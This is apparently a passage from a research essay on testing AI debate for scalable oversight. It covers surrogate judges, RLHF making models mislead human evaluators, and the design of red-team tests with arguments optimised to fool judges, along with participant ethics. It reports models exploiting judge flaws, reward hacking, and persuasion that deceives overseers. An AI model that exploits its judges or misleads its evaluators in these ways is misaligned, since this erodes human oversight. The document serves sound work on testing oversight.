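Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, carried out the first four steps. Their questions were about short stories that the judge couldn't see. They used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, after training it on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments. Without this training, the model was overconfident and agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant was right only half the time.

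A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, played both debaters. At each turn it wrote two speeches for the same side, and the researchers ran the debate to its end from each one. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. Training then made the higher-reward speech more likely.

This is much stronger selection than picking the best of four. Arnesen and colleagues set β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, to 0.5 but also multiplied rewards by 7. Ignoring a small extra term, ideal training would multiply the probability of a speech that is certain to win, relative to one that is certain to lose, by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Actual training falls short of the ideal, but testing the judge on the original debater's arguments clearly couldn't have bounded its error rate on the trained debater's arguments.

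The trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated transcripts. On 433 new questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate when both debaters were trained than when neither was. Training a consultant did not produce a similar gain. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates and 68% of consultancies.

This result is evidence for debate because the debaters had been trained to win, not just prompted. Still, the judge was wrong in about 23% of debates, and accuracy could have fallen on some questions despite the average gain of four points. The gain also seems to have come more from evidence than from rebuttal. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, and verdicts were just as accurate when each debater had only one turn and could not reply. The test therefore provides little evidence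 about whether an honest debater can prevent a wrong verdict by exposing a false argument, which matters most when that argument has been optimised.

Arnesen and colleagues also had a second judge, an untrained GPT-4o, evaluate the debates. The debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. Consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked on one model, while debaters had learned something more general. But win rates are averages over many debates, so two judges can agree almost perfectly on which debater is stronger and still be misled by different arguments.

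Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and others in which training debaters with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's flaws.

### When the judge stops checking

Surrogates differ in how they respond to an argument. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a second copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Nothing was hidden from the judge, and a program could check every answer. In the baseline, a form of consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

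The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

Adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of debater and judge. The changes for the other two pairs, +1.4 and −0.2 points, could have been due to chance. In the three pairs that improved, the judge approved fewer bad solutions.

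Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the successful and unsuccessful pairs. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. They then sampled the judges' reasoning. Among correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B, an unsuccessful judge, made an independent check in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. The other unsuccessful judge, Qwen3-4B, dropped from 67% to 53%. Once a critic was present, these judges tended to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is a hypothesis, since they tested only five pairs.

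Before launching any attack, a tester can measure both conditions by scoring the critic and the judge separately and reading the judge's reasoning. If adding an honest critic makes no difference, the critic may know no more than the judge, or the judge may not be checking. A judge that doesn't check is also a poor stand-in for a careful person.

All the critics in this study gave their own opinion, so their errors were ordinary mistakes. In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. These judges did check, but we don't know how well they would do against a critic trained to mislead them.

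Other comparisons between protocols also depend on the models acting in good faith. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two models look for the source of their disagreement and change their answers along the way. Weaker model judges were right 62.1% of the time after this process, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. But this ranking may not hold under attack, because Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they say that both protocols are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model.

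### People and models judging the same kind of debate

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues is the most direct evidence on whether a model can stand in for a human judge. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. Judges chose a statement before and after each debate.

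People brought their own beliefs to the task, and about half held a mistaken general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a working quantum computer. The researchers tested models as they were and also instructed some to hold the same false beliefs.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| All 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
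| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| The 45 people with a false general belief | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to hold a false belief | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told to hold a false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2, told to hold a false belief | 16.7% | 5.6% |

The models without an assigned belief were poor substitutes for people. The relevant facts were probably in their training data, so they were much more accurate than people before the debate. After it, the five commercial models were wrong between 4% and 21% of the time, compared with 42% for people. A tester who relied on one of those models would greatly underestimate how often these arguments mislead people. The accuracy of Gemma, a small model with publicly available weights, fell by almost 25 points in the debates. Someone who tested only Gemma might have rejected a protocol that helps people.

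Assigning models a false belief brought their starting accuracy closer to that of mistaken people, but they didn't respond to arguments in the same way. Debate corrected many of the people, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 became less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, so the result depends on the model. The instructions may partly explain the difference from people, because they told the model both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change its answer if the debate gave good enough reasons. A model that keeps its false belief may just be following the first instruction.

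The human results also need some caution. The overall improvement was statistically significant, but the gain among the 45 people with false beliefs was not significant after correction for multiple tests. People started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Afterwards, 53 of the 92 were right (95% confidence interval roughly 47% to 68%), so their final accuracy was not clearly better than guessing.

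Models and people also differed when the researchers combined their votes. Majority votes among groups of three people were correct 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. For panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 53.8%, which could be chance. Copies of one model are likely to share their errors, so we can't tell from such a panel how well a vote among different people would work.

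Carro and colleagues note that their debaters defended fixed statements, so the results concern average-case robustness. Nobody searched for the statements or arguments most likely to mislead. The study shows that models and people can respond differently to ordinary arguments, and a tester has no reason to expect them to agree more closely on optimised ones.

### What makes a surrogate valid

A surrogate is valid for this purpose to the extent that arguments that mislead it also mislead people. Similar overall accuracy is not enough. Suppose a model and a group of people judge the same 1,000 arguments and each get 20 wrong, an error rate of 2%. An attacker who selects the arguments that mislead the model will mislead the people every time if the two sets of 20 are identical, and never if the sets don't overlap.

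A surrogate fitted to human data has a better chance of sharing human weaknesses. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used this approach for simple choices:

1. They trained a neural network on records of people's choices in a task, so that it could predict what a person would choose next.
2. They trained a second model, the adversary, against this network until it could steer the network's choices towards a target.
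3. They let the adversary interact with people.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options. The adversary decided when each option would give a reward, but had to assign the same number of rewards to both. It had learned from the network how to time the rewards, and it steered people towards its target option. The method also worked in a task about holding back a response and in one about social decisions.

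Arnesen and colleagues did the equivalent of the first two steps for debate. They fitted a judge model to human verdicts and trained debaters against it, but used another model instead of people for the final check.

Debate is also a harder case because debaters can write arguments unlike anything in the surrogate's training data, and training encourages them to do so if that helps them win. A history of choices between two options is simple enough for a network to learn from many similar examples. Arnesen and colleagues saw a possible sign of this difficulty before they had trained any model to win. Their judge sided with the untrained consultant only 36% of the time, although the consultant was right half the time. They suspected that the consultant was less skilled than the people and the GPT-4 model whose speeches the judge had learned from, or that its speeches were too different from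 theirs.

Inputs that no person would recognise as an argument can also fool language-model judges, so a tester should exclude attacks that succeed this way before trying the rest on human judges.

Research on images shows that attacks developed on machines can also work on people, but the effect may be weak. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that image changes designed with machine-learning models also influence how people classify the images, but affect machines far more. An attack's success rate on a surrogate model therefore doesn't estimate its success rate on people.

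The choice of comparison can also make transfer look stronger than it is. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* describes a picture of a fluorescent orange curve that an image classifier confidently labels a volcano. If the other options were a dog and a bicycle, people might choose "volcano" without seeing one. The experimenters instead offered a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which all have a similar bright streak. In a debate test, the equivalent comparison is with ordinary arguments for the same wrong answers. If people often accept those too, the questions are probably just difficult, and the surrogate has contributed nothing.

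### Reading a transfer result

Suppose people accept 2% of ordinary arguments for wrong answers to a set of questions. A tester finds 200 arguments that mislead the surrogate and shows each to one person. If these arguments are no more or less persuasive to people than ordinary ones, about four of the 200 should succeed.

If 30 succeed, the success rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 21%, so chance can't explain the difference from 2%. The tester has then found a human weakness, partly by using the surrogate.

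An attacker could succeed more than 15% of the time. Some of the 30 people may have made random errors, so the tester shows the same 30 arguments to 30 new people. If 24 of the new people are also misled, an attacker who used only these arguments would succeed about 80% of the time on those questions.

Now suppose only five of the 200 arguments succeed. With a base rate of 2%, five or more would succeed by chance about 37% of the time, so this result is no evidence that the surrogate's weaknesses carry over to people. People may be hard to mislead, but the result doesn't show that either, because the arguments were optimised against a model. The model may have been misled by things that people ignore and unaffected by things that confuse them, in which case the search missed the arguments that would have worked on people. The upper end of the confidence interval, about 6%, therefore applies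 only to arguments found with this surrogate.

The tester can also learn from testing the surrogate on arguments already known to mislead people. Suppose earlier experiments have produced 40 arguments that reliably do so, for example by changing the meaning of a term halfway through, and none was used to fit the surrogate. If only ten of the 40 mislead the surrogate, it misses most known human weaknesses, and the five successes out of 200 are very little evidence that people are hard to mislead. If 35 do, the low success rate is somewhat better evidence, although the surrogate may still miss weaknesses that nobody has discovered. The debaters at OpenAI discovered the ambiguity attack by arguing in front of human judges, and a tester whose surrogate does badly on this test will have to search for attacks the same way.

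## Designing a test with arguments optimised to mislead

In a red-team test, testers try to make a system fail. Here the target is a human judge instead of a surrogate, and the result is an attack success rate. What the rate means for debate depends on choices the testers make in advance, especially whether the judge also hears an honest opponent.

### What training for approval did to human error

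*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that optimising for human approval can make people err more often. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a reward model to predict what people will approve of, then trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Wen and colleagues compared how people judged a model's answers before and after this training.

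The researchers used two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. For the passages, they tried two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on chatbot users' general preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

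The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Each group judged answers to 250 questions. Evaluators never saw the same question twice and didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | All errors, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
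|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the last column only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of right and wrong answers can't explain the increase. These figures are in effect attack success rates, although nobody had told the model to mislead.

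The increase was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators making more errors after the model was trained, depending on the task and reward. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so reduced effort doesn't explain the increase. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for being correct, its answers improved and false approvals rose much less.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. The reward models for the passage task never saw the passages, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The language model saw such short extracts that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer language model and full passages for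 both models, correct answers rose from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues had told them that the limited information was deliberate, to imitate realistic human evaluation.

This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it matters less for a red-team test. An attacker assigned to the wrong answer can't earn a reward by being right, and neither could a model that hadn't seen enough of the passage. Wen and colleagues measured how much human error can rise in that situation, but they used only 45 evaluators, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study.

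Two larger studies tested people against language models that researchers had prompted to persuade but had not trained against their audience. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, and 35.4% of the time when the persuader was a person who earned money for succeeding.

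*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that language models changed people's opinions on British policy more than elite competitive debaters did. Opinions on policy can't be marked right or wrong, so the study can rank persuaders but can't measure an error rate. In both studies, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, people heard from one adviser and no opponent.

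### The assumption and the questions

A test can contradict an assumption only if the assumption is specific enough. The claim that "human judges are reliable", for example, is too vague for any particular error rate to refute. Suppose instead that a developer's protocol relies on judges accepting the wrong answer to at most 10% of leaf questions about sign-up code, after a debater has argued for it with the best of 64 drafts and an honest opponent has replied. If judges in a test accepted the wrong answer 30% of the time under those conditions, the result would refute the assumption.

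The tester also has to define what counts as a wrong decision. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a form of debate in which judges may remain undecided and should choose a side only after seeing a fully satisfactory case for it. In the New York University experiment with human debaters, judges were confidently wrong on only 6–7% of questions, less than half of their errors. Carro and colleagues also found that confident verdicts were more often right. People's verdicts after debates were right 61% of the time overall, and 74% when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100.

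Discarding uncertain verdicts may reduce errors, but optimised arguments could make this less effective. In the passage task, training the model made evaluators fully confident in more of its wrong answers. A tester should separately report how often judges are confident but wrong when arguments are optimised to mislead, along with the share of cases they leave undecided.

The test needs questions whose answers the tester can check but the judge can't easily find. One example is whether a program contains a planted password leak. Bowman describes GPQA, a set of science questions that experts in the relevant subfield can answer but scientists from other fields usually get wrong, even after searching online for half an hour or more. A test can also hide a story from the judge, but in a long enough debate the debaters will quote the entire story and the judge can read it.

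The right answer should be "yes" for some questions and "no" for others. In the password example, an attacker tests soundness by hiding a leak and completeness by persuading the judge that a safe program leaks. UK AISI warns that auditors may struggle to stay attentive when almost everything they check is harmless, so a test in which half the programs leak may overestimate how well judges do when only one in a thousand leaks. Giving a separate group of judges mostly safe programs would measure this effect.

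### The attacker's goal, information and effort

The attacker's goal should be to get the judge to reach a wrong verdict on the assigned question. General persuasiveness is a poor substitute, because a judge can find an argument impressive without changing their decision.

The attacker should have at least the information that training would give a dishonest debater. That includes the rules, the opponent's earlier statements and a large set of past verdicts from similar judges. If the attacker in the test has never seen a human verdict, a low success rate is weak evidence that a debater that has received thousands of them as rewards would also rarely succeed.

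The tester should record attack effort: the number of drafts per argument, the amount of training against a surrogate and the number of human verdicts used. The debate rules also limit the attacker. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, unrestricted language models averaged 294 words per reply, and elite debaters averaged 54. When the researchers held a model to about 51 words and a human writing speed, its advantage over specially coached debaters disappeared. A test with 50-word statements could therefore underestimate the danger in a protocol that allows 300 words.

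Human attackers are still useful because they can notice when a judge is confused in an unexpected way. A tester can use people to look for new weaknesses and models to generate many arguments.

### Why the judge should hear an opponent

Suppose an attacker persuades a lone judge that `form[3]` is the phone number. If an honest opponent then shows that `form[0]` is the customer's name and the judge changes their mind, the attack works in consultancy but not in debate.

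Completeness and soundness both concern an honest debater facing a dishonest one. Misleading a judge who hears only the dishonest side doesn't contradict either property. For a claim about debate, what matters is how often judges are wrong after the honest side has had its chance to reply. (If a protocol lets only one side speak before the judge answers a leaf question, the result without a reply is the relevant one.)

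There is some evidence that opponents help. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in earlier human consultancies occurred because the consultant obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent can bring back to the judge's attention. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly from 51.3% to 48.8% when people questioned a lone consultant, whereas it rose with debate, though the two groups started at different levels. They also cite work by Kenton and others from 2026 as the first evidence that training models with debate leads to less reward hacking than standard training on AI feedback. (Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task properly.)

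Bowman points out that without an opponent, safety depends almost entirely on the judge's own reasoning, which would have to be nearly infallible. A lone judge also has to ask about everything the adviser might have left out. In the New York University experiment, debates were 68% as long as consultancies.

But an opponent can't point out the flaw in an obfuscated argument, because neither side can find it. Even when the opponent finds a flaw, the judge may not recognise it. Bowman asks whether people have blind spots that persist however often someone corrects them, and says there is little evidence either way. He also concedes that his approach fails if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge.

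These failures have different remedies, so the researchers should record for each debate whether the opponent located the flaw. Someone who knows the correct answer but not the judge's verdict can determine this from the transcript. The test also needs questions where the flaw is hard to find. If the researchers tell the honest debater where they planted the flaw, rebuttal will look more effective than it would be in practice.

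The honest debater should be as strong as the attacker, with the same underlying model, number of drafts, information and word limit. Otherwise, the test may only show that the better-prepared side wins. Even with equal resources, the honest side has an easier task than in doubly-efficient debate, whose guarantee covers dishonest opponents with unlimited computing power.

Finally, the tester has to optimise the arguments with the opponent present to find out how well debate withstands an attacker who expects a reply. An argument chosen because it misleads a judge who hears no reply may be easy to rebut, while a slightly less persuasive one may survive rebuttal. Adding an opponent after choosing the arguments only measures how much rebuttal reduces their effect.

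### Controls, fresh judges and a plan fixed in advance

A control group of judges shows how much of the error the optimisation caused. These judges see ordinary arguments for the same wrong answers, written by the same model at the same length but without any selection. A smaller group that sees no arguments, like the people who took Liu, Salvi and colleagues' quiz alone, shows how often judges are wrong before anyone tries to persuade them.

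Both comparisons also account for mistakes in entering answers. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, four participants seem to have rejected the model's wrong guess only because they entered the opposite of what they meant.

Judges who helped select the arguments can't also be used to measure how often those arguments mislead. Suppose 1,000 arguments each have a 10% chance of misleading any judge, and two judges see each one. About ten arguments will mislead both judges by chance. If those ten are selected, their success rate is 100% with the original judges but 10% with new ones. The final test should use new questions as well as new judges.

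Before collecting the final verdicts, the tester should publish a plan, or preregistration, that names the main outcome, the threshold, the number of judges, the analysis and the grounds for excluding anyone. Recchia and colleagues excluded people who averaged less than two minutes per question or failed more than three comprehension questions, and recruited replacements. A tester who chose such rules after seeing the verdicts might exclude the people the attack had misled.

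Recchia and colleagues had to correct logical errors in their published plan, and some of their planned statistical models failed to converge, meaning the software couldn't find a stable solution. They reported simpler models alongside the planned ones. Running the whole analysis on simulated verdicts beforehand would reveal most such problems with little effort.

The plan also needs two stopping rules. The first limits the effort put into the attack, such as 64 drafts per argument and a fixed amount of training, so that "the attack failed" has a definite meaning. The second fixes when to stop collecting verdicts. A tester who checks for a significant difference at five points during the study, and stops as soon as one appears, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of the intended 5%.

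### A worked design

Suppose a developer wants to test the 10% assumption about sign-up code. The tester prepares 600 leaf questions, using 400 to develop the attack and keeping 200 for the final measurement. Each question is whether a particular line writes the password to a log, and running the program shows the answer. The attacker and the honest opponent are copies of the same model, both trained against the same surrogate. For each statement, both submit the best of 64 drafts.

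The test has five arms. Three judges see each question in each arm, which gives 600 verdicts per arm on arguments for the wrong answer. In the two arms without an opponent, judges also see an equal number of cases in which the adviser is right, since otherwise they could succeed by always rejecting the advice. This makes 4,200 verdicts in total, which requires 700 judges at six cases per judge and about 700 hours of judging at ten minutes per case. All the judges must have consented to a study in which some arguments are misleading.

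As in an ordinary test, several verdicts on one question don't count as independent cases. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the 600 verdicts in an arm, three per question, are equivalent to 600/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 300 independent ones. With 30 judges on each of 20 questions, the 600 verdicts would be equivalent to only about 39. Adding questions therefore improves the estimate of an average more than adding judges to the same questions.

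The main result is the attack success rate when the attacker has prepared for an opponent and the opponent is present. If its entire 95% confidence interval is above 10%, the test refutes the assumption. If it is entirely below 10%, the assumption has survived this attacker. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The table gives invented attack success rates for three possible outcomes.

| Arm | Attack succeeds | Attack fails | Attack succeeds only without an opponent |
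|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arguments, no opponent | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Ordinary arguments, opponent | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Optimised arguments, no opponent | 46% | 14% | 46% |
| The same optimised arguments, opponent | 24% | 5% | 5% |
| Arguments optimised for debate, opponent | 38% | 6% | 6% |

**The attack succeeds.** In the main result, the attacker's success rate is 38%, with an interval of about 33% to 44%, so the assumption is false for these judges and questions. A stronger attacker could only make the result worse. Adding an opponent reduced the success rate of the original arguments from 46% to 24%, and a tester who stopped there would have reported 24%. The attacker recovered most of the loss by preparing for rebuttal.

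The transcripts help identify what to fix because they show whether the opponent located the flaw. Suppose the opponent missed it in 30% of these debates, and judges were wrong in 80% of those. In the other 70%, the opponent located the flaw, but judges were still wrong 20% of the time. Of the 38% overall error rate, 24 percentage points come from debates where the opponent missed the flaw and 14 from debates where the opponent located it. Training judges to recognise flaws would mainly reduce the 14 points. Reducing the other 24 calls for a stronger opponent or a protocol that doesn't require anyone to find the flaw.

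**The attack fails.** The main result is 6%, with an interval of about 4% to 9%, so the assumption survives under the registered rule. But even without an opponent, the optimised arguments succeed only 14% of the time, compared with 12% for ordinary ones, and that difference could easily be chance. The results therefore don't show that the attacker was capable of misleading anyone. The tester should try a different attacker before relying on the 6% figure, and applying it to more capable debaters would require a separate argument.

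**The attack succeeds only without an opponent.** The main result is again 6%, but this time it is better evidence for debate. The same attacker misled people 46% of the time when nobody replied, so it could clearly find human weaknesses. When an opponent replied to exactly the same arguments, they misled people only 5% of the time. The tester assigned judges to the arms at random, so the opponent probably caused the drop. The result is also strong evidence against using a lone adviser for this kind of question.

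The average may still hide a high error rate on some questions. Suppose experts rated the flaw as hard to locate in 40 of the 200 questions, and judges were wrong on 20% of those and 2.5% of the other 160, which averages to 6%. The interval for the hard questions is roughly 12% to 32%, entirely above the threshold. The assumption therefore fails on the questions that matter most, since a dishonest debater may steer towards them. The plan should specify in advance that hard questions will be compared with the rest.

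The tester should also look for questions on which all three judges were wrong. If each verdict independently had a 6% chance of being wrong, this would happen on about one question in 4,600. Two such questions among 200 would suggest systematic error, and the tester should put those questions to new judges.

### Faults that distort the result

Many tests use weak attackers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that ordinary crowd workers shifted opinions by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale. The best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people shifted them by 7.2 points and elite debaters by 8.3, compared with about 12.9 for language models. Eight hours of coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' results. The study measured changes in opinion, but its results suggest that a test with casually recruited human attackers could greatly underestimate what current models can do.

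Reusing judges can distort the result in either direction. Liu, Salvi and colleagues found that people became less likely to follow the language model over repeated interactions, whereas human persuaders didn't lose influence. Judges who learn to distrust the attacker during a test will make it look weaker than it would be against new judges. Tired judges may make it look stronger. Carro and colleagues avoided both problems by giving each person only one debate. If that is too expensive, the tester can withhold feedback until the end and report the success rate on judges' first cases separately.

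Errors in the answer key are especially harmful in this kind of test. If the key is wrong for six of 200 questions, the attacker is unknowingly defending the truth on those six and will probably win. If the attack succeeds on 6% of the questions, or 12 in total, those six could be half of the successes. An attacker who can choose questions will favour the ones with wrong keys. Experts should therefore recheck the answers to questions on which the attack succeeded, mixed with an equal number on which it failed, without knowing which are which.

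Some models won't argue properly for a false answer, because their developers have trained them to be truthful. Carro and colleagues were concerned that the two debaters might end up arguing for the same position in different words, so they required each one to argue consistently for its assigned side. Elasky and colleagues note that forcing a model to defend falsehoods can also make consultancy look weaker than it is, and they let their models defend their own answers instead. A red-team test can't let every model do this, because it needs someone to argue for the wrong answer.

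The tester can at least measure the problem by having someone check whether the attacker really defended its assigned side. Suppose it didn't in 30% of cases and misled judges in 20% of the rest. The overall attack success rate would be 14%, which would understate the danger from a model that always did.

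## Consent and protection for participants who are misled

If the attack on sign-up code works as well as in the first imagined outcome, 228 of the 600 verdicts in the main arm will be wrong. The participants who gave those verdicts will leave with false beliefs about how programs work unless the researchers correct them. The test can't avoid causing such errors, because its purpose is to count them, so participants' protection depends on what they agree to beforehand and what they learn afterwards.

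### Hiding the purpose and showing false arguments

A study can hide its purpose, for example by telling people that they are rating how readable some technical explanations are. Those participants haven't agreed to let anyone try to mislead them. People who judge a debate knowing that some arguments will be false have agreed to this, even if they don't know which statements are false.

Universities define deception differently. Radford University's *Deception or Incomplete Disclosure in Research* (2024) defines it as giving false information that intentionally misleads people about a key aspect of the research, and treats incomplete disclosure separately. The University of Oxford's *Research Involving the Deception of Adult Participants* (2021) counts withholding some information about the aims or process as deception. The persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues probably involved deception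 under Oxford's definition because, although all participants gave informed consent, the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

A debate study rarely needs to hide its purpose. Researchers can tell participants that one side may be lying without giving them an advantage over judges in real use, who also know this because it is the reason for having two sides. The warning doesn't give participants an easy defence either. Someone who distrusts a lone adviser can reject everything the adviser says, but a judge who distrusts two opposing debaters equally must still choose between them, unless the rules allow "undecided".

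### Does a warning make judges too careful?

One objection is that a research warning makes people more vigilant than they would be at work. Employees who have judged 200 debates in a week, nearly all about harmless code, may know that a debater can lie but no longer expect it, whereas participants who have just signed a form about misleading arguments will be looking for them. The test would then understate the attack success rate.

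People can be persuaded even when they know they are talking to an AI. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), an AFP report, researchers told participants that they would be speaking with AI, and the chatbots still moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while a chatbot that argued its case covertly for eight weeks shifted them by only 0.034. But the covert chatbot raised its arguments only when the topic came up naturally, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness. Telling participants that an adviser is an AI also doesn't warn them that it may be lying.

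A tester can measure the effect of a warning directly. All participants consent to reading some false arguments and to learning certain details of the study only at the end. The tester then randomly gives each judge one of two instructions:

- The working instruction is the text that real judges would receive, which explains that the debaters disagree and that one of them may be lying.
- The heightened instruction adds a reminder before every case that an attacker chose these arguments because they mislead people.

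Both groups judge the same debates. In half of them, the attacker argues that a leaky program is safe, and in the other half that a safe program leaks. The table shows invented error rates, with two possible results for the heightened instruction.

| Instruction | Leaky program judged safe | Safe program judged leaky | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 38% | 22% | 30% |
| Heightened, if judges become more discerning | 26% | 14% | 20% |
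| Heightened, if judges only suspect more leaks | 26% | 34% | 30% |

A tester who used only leaky programs couldn't distinguish the last two rows. If judges become more discerning, a test with the heightened instruction would understate the average attack success rate by ten percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference between 30% and 20% takes about 300 independent verdicts per group.

The result under the working instruction should be the main one. It may still be too low, because both groups have read a consent form that mentions false arguments. A third group could consent several weeks earlier, receive no reminder, and judge a long series of debates in which attacks are rare. This would be closer to routine work while still informing every participant.

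### What the rules require

Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) permits deception only if the study's expected scientific, educational or applied value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. Researchers may not deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain any deception as early as is feasible, preferably when a person finishes taking part and at the latest when data collection ends, and must let people withdraw their data.

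Standard 8.08 requires researchers to offer participants prompt information about the study and to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know of. This applies whether or not the study counts as deceptive, so even a tester who disclosed everything in the consent form must correct a participant who now thinks that `form[3]` is the phone number.

In the United States, the Common Rule covers research on people that federal agencies conduct or support. Its text, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations under *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018), provides two routes for a study that withholds information. Under section 46.116(f), an ethics board (an institutional review board, or IRB) may approve a consent process that omits or alters some of the usual information if:

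- the study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or routine examinations;
- researchers could not practicably carry it out otherwise;
- any use of identifiable private information is necessary in that form;
- the change does not harm participants' rights or welfare;
- participants receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

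The other route is an exemption from full review, in section 46.104(d)(3), for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. The researchers must also have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The study may deceive participants about its nature or purposes only if they first agree to take part knowing that they will be unaware of these or misled about them. SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from a committee that advises the US health department, explains that full review would add little protection because the risk is low and prior agreement respects people's autonomy.

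A debate test on invented code could qualify, but one that tried to change people's minds about vaccines might not, because a false belief could affect their health long after the study. A study that an AI company funds itself may fall outside the Common Rule, but the company should still ask an independent board to review it.

The British Psychological Society's *Code of Human Research Ethics*, which the University of Oxford procedure quotes, allows deception only where it is essential to the research, the research has strong scientific merit, and the researchers have a plan for managing risk and relieving harm. Under the code, deception is inappropriate if participants are likely to object, or to feel discomfort or anger, when they learn the truth. A tester can check this in a small pilot study by asking participants, after the debriefing, whether they would have agreed to take part had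 they known everything.

### What an ethics board would ask

The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) lists conditions close to those above and adds that researchers should not deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. A study of optimised arguments is most likely to break this last condition. Some people who would happily judge debates would refuse to be test subjects for a system trained on thousands of human mistakes. Researchers should therefore disclose on the consent form that an AI system has selected arguments for their power to mislead. They need not describe the techniques, since that would train the judges to recognise them.

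A board would also ask why the tester can't use language models instead of people. A model's errors don't show which arguments mislead people, but screening arguments on models first reduces the number of people exposed to ones too weak to be informative. BYU's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* calls for a timeline of the debriefing and says researchers should watch for distress and respond to it.

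If judges earn a bonus for each correct verdict, those assigned to the strongest attack will earn less because of how the study treated them. The tester can avoid this by paying everyone the full bonus at the end and telling participants beforehand that the payment rules may change in their favour.

### The University of Zurich experiment

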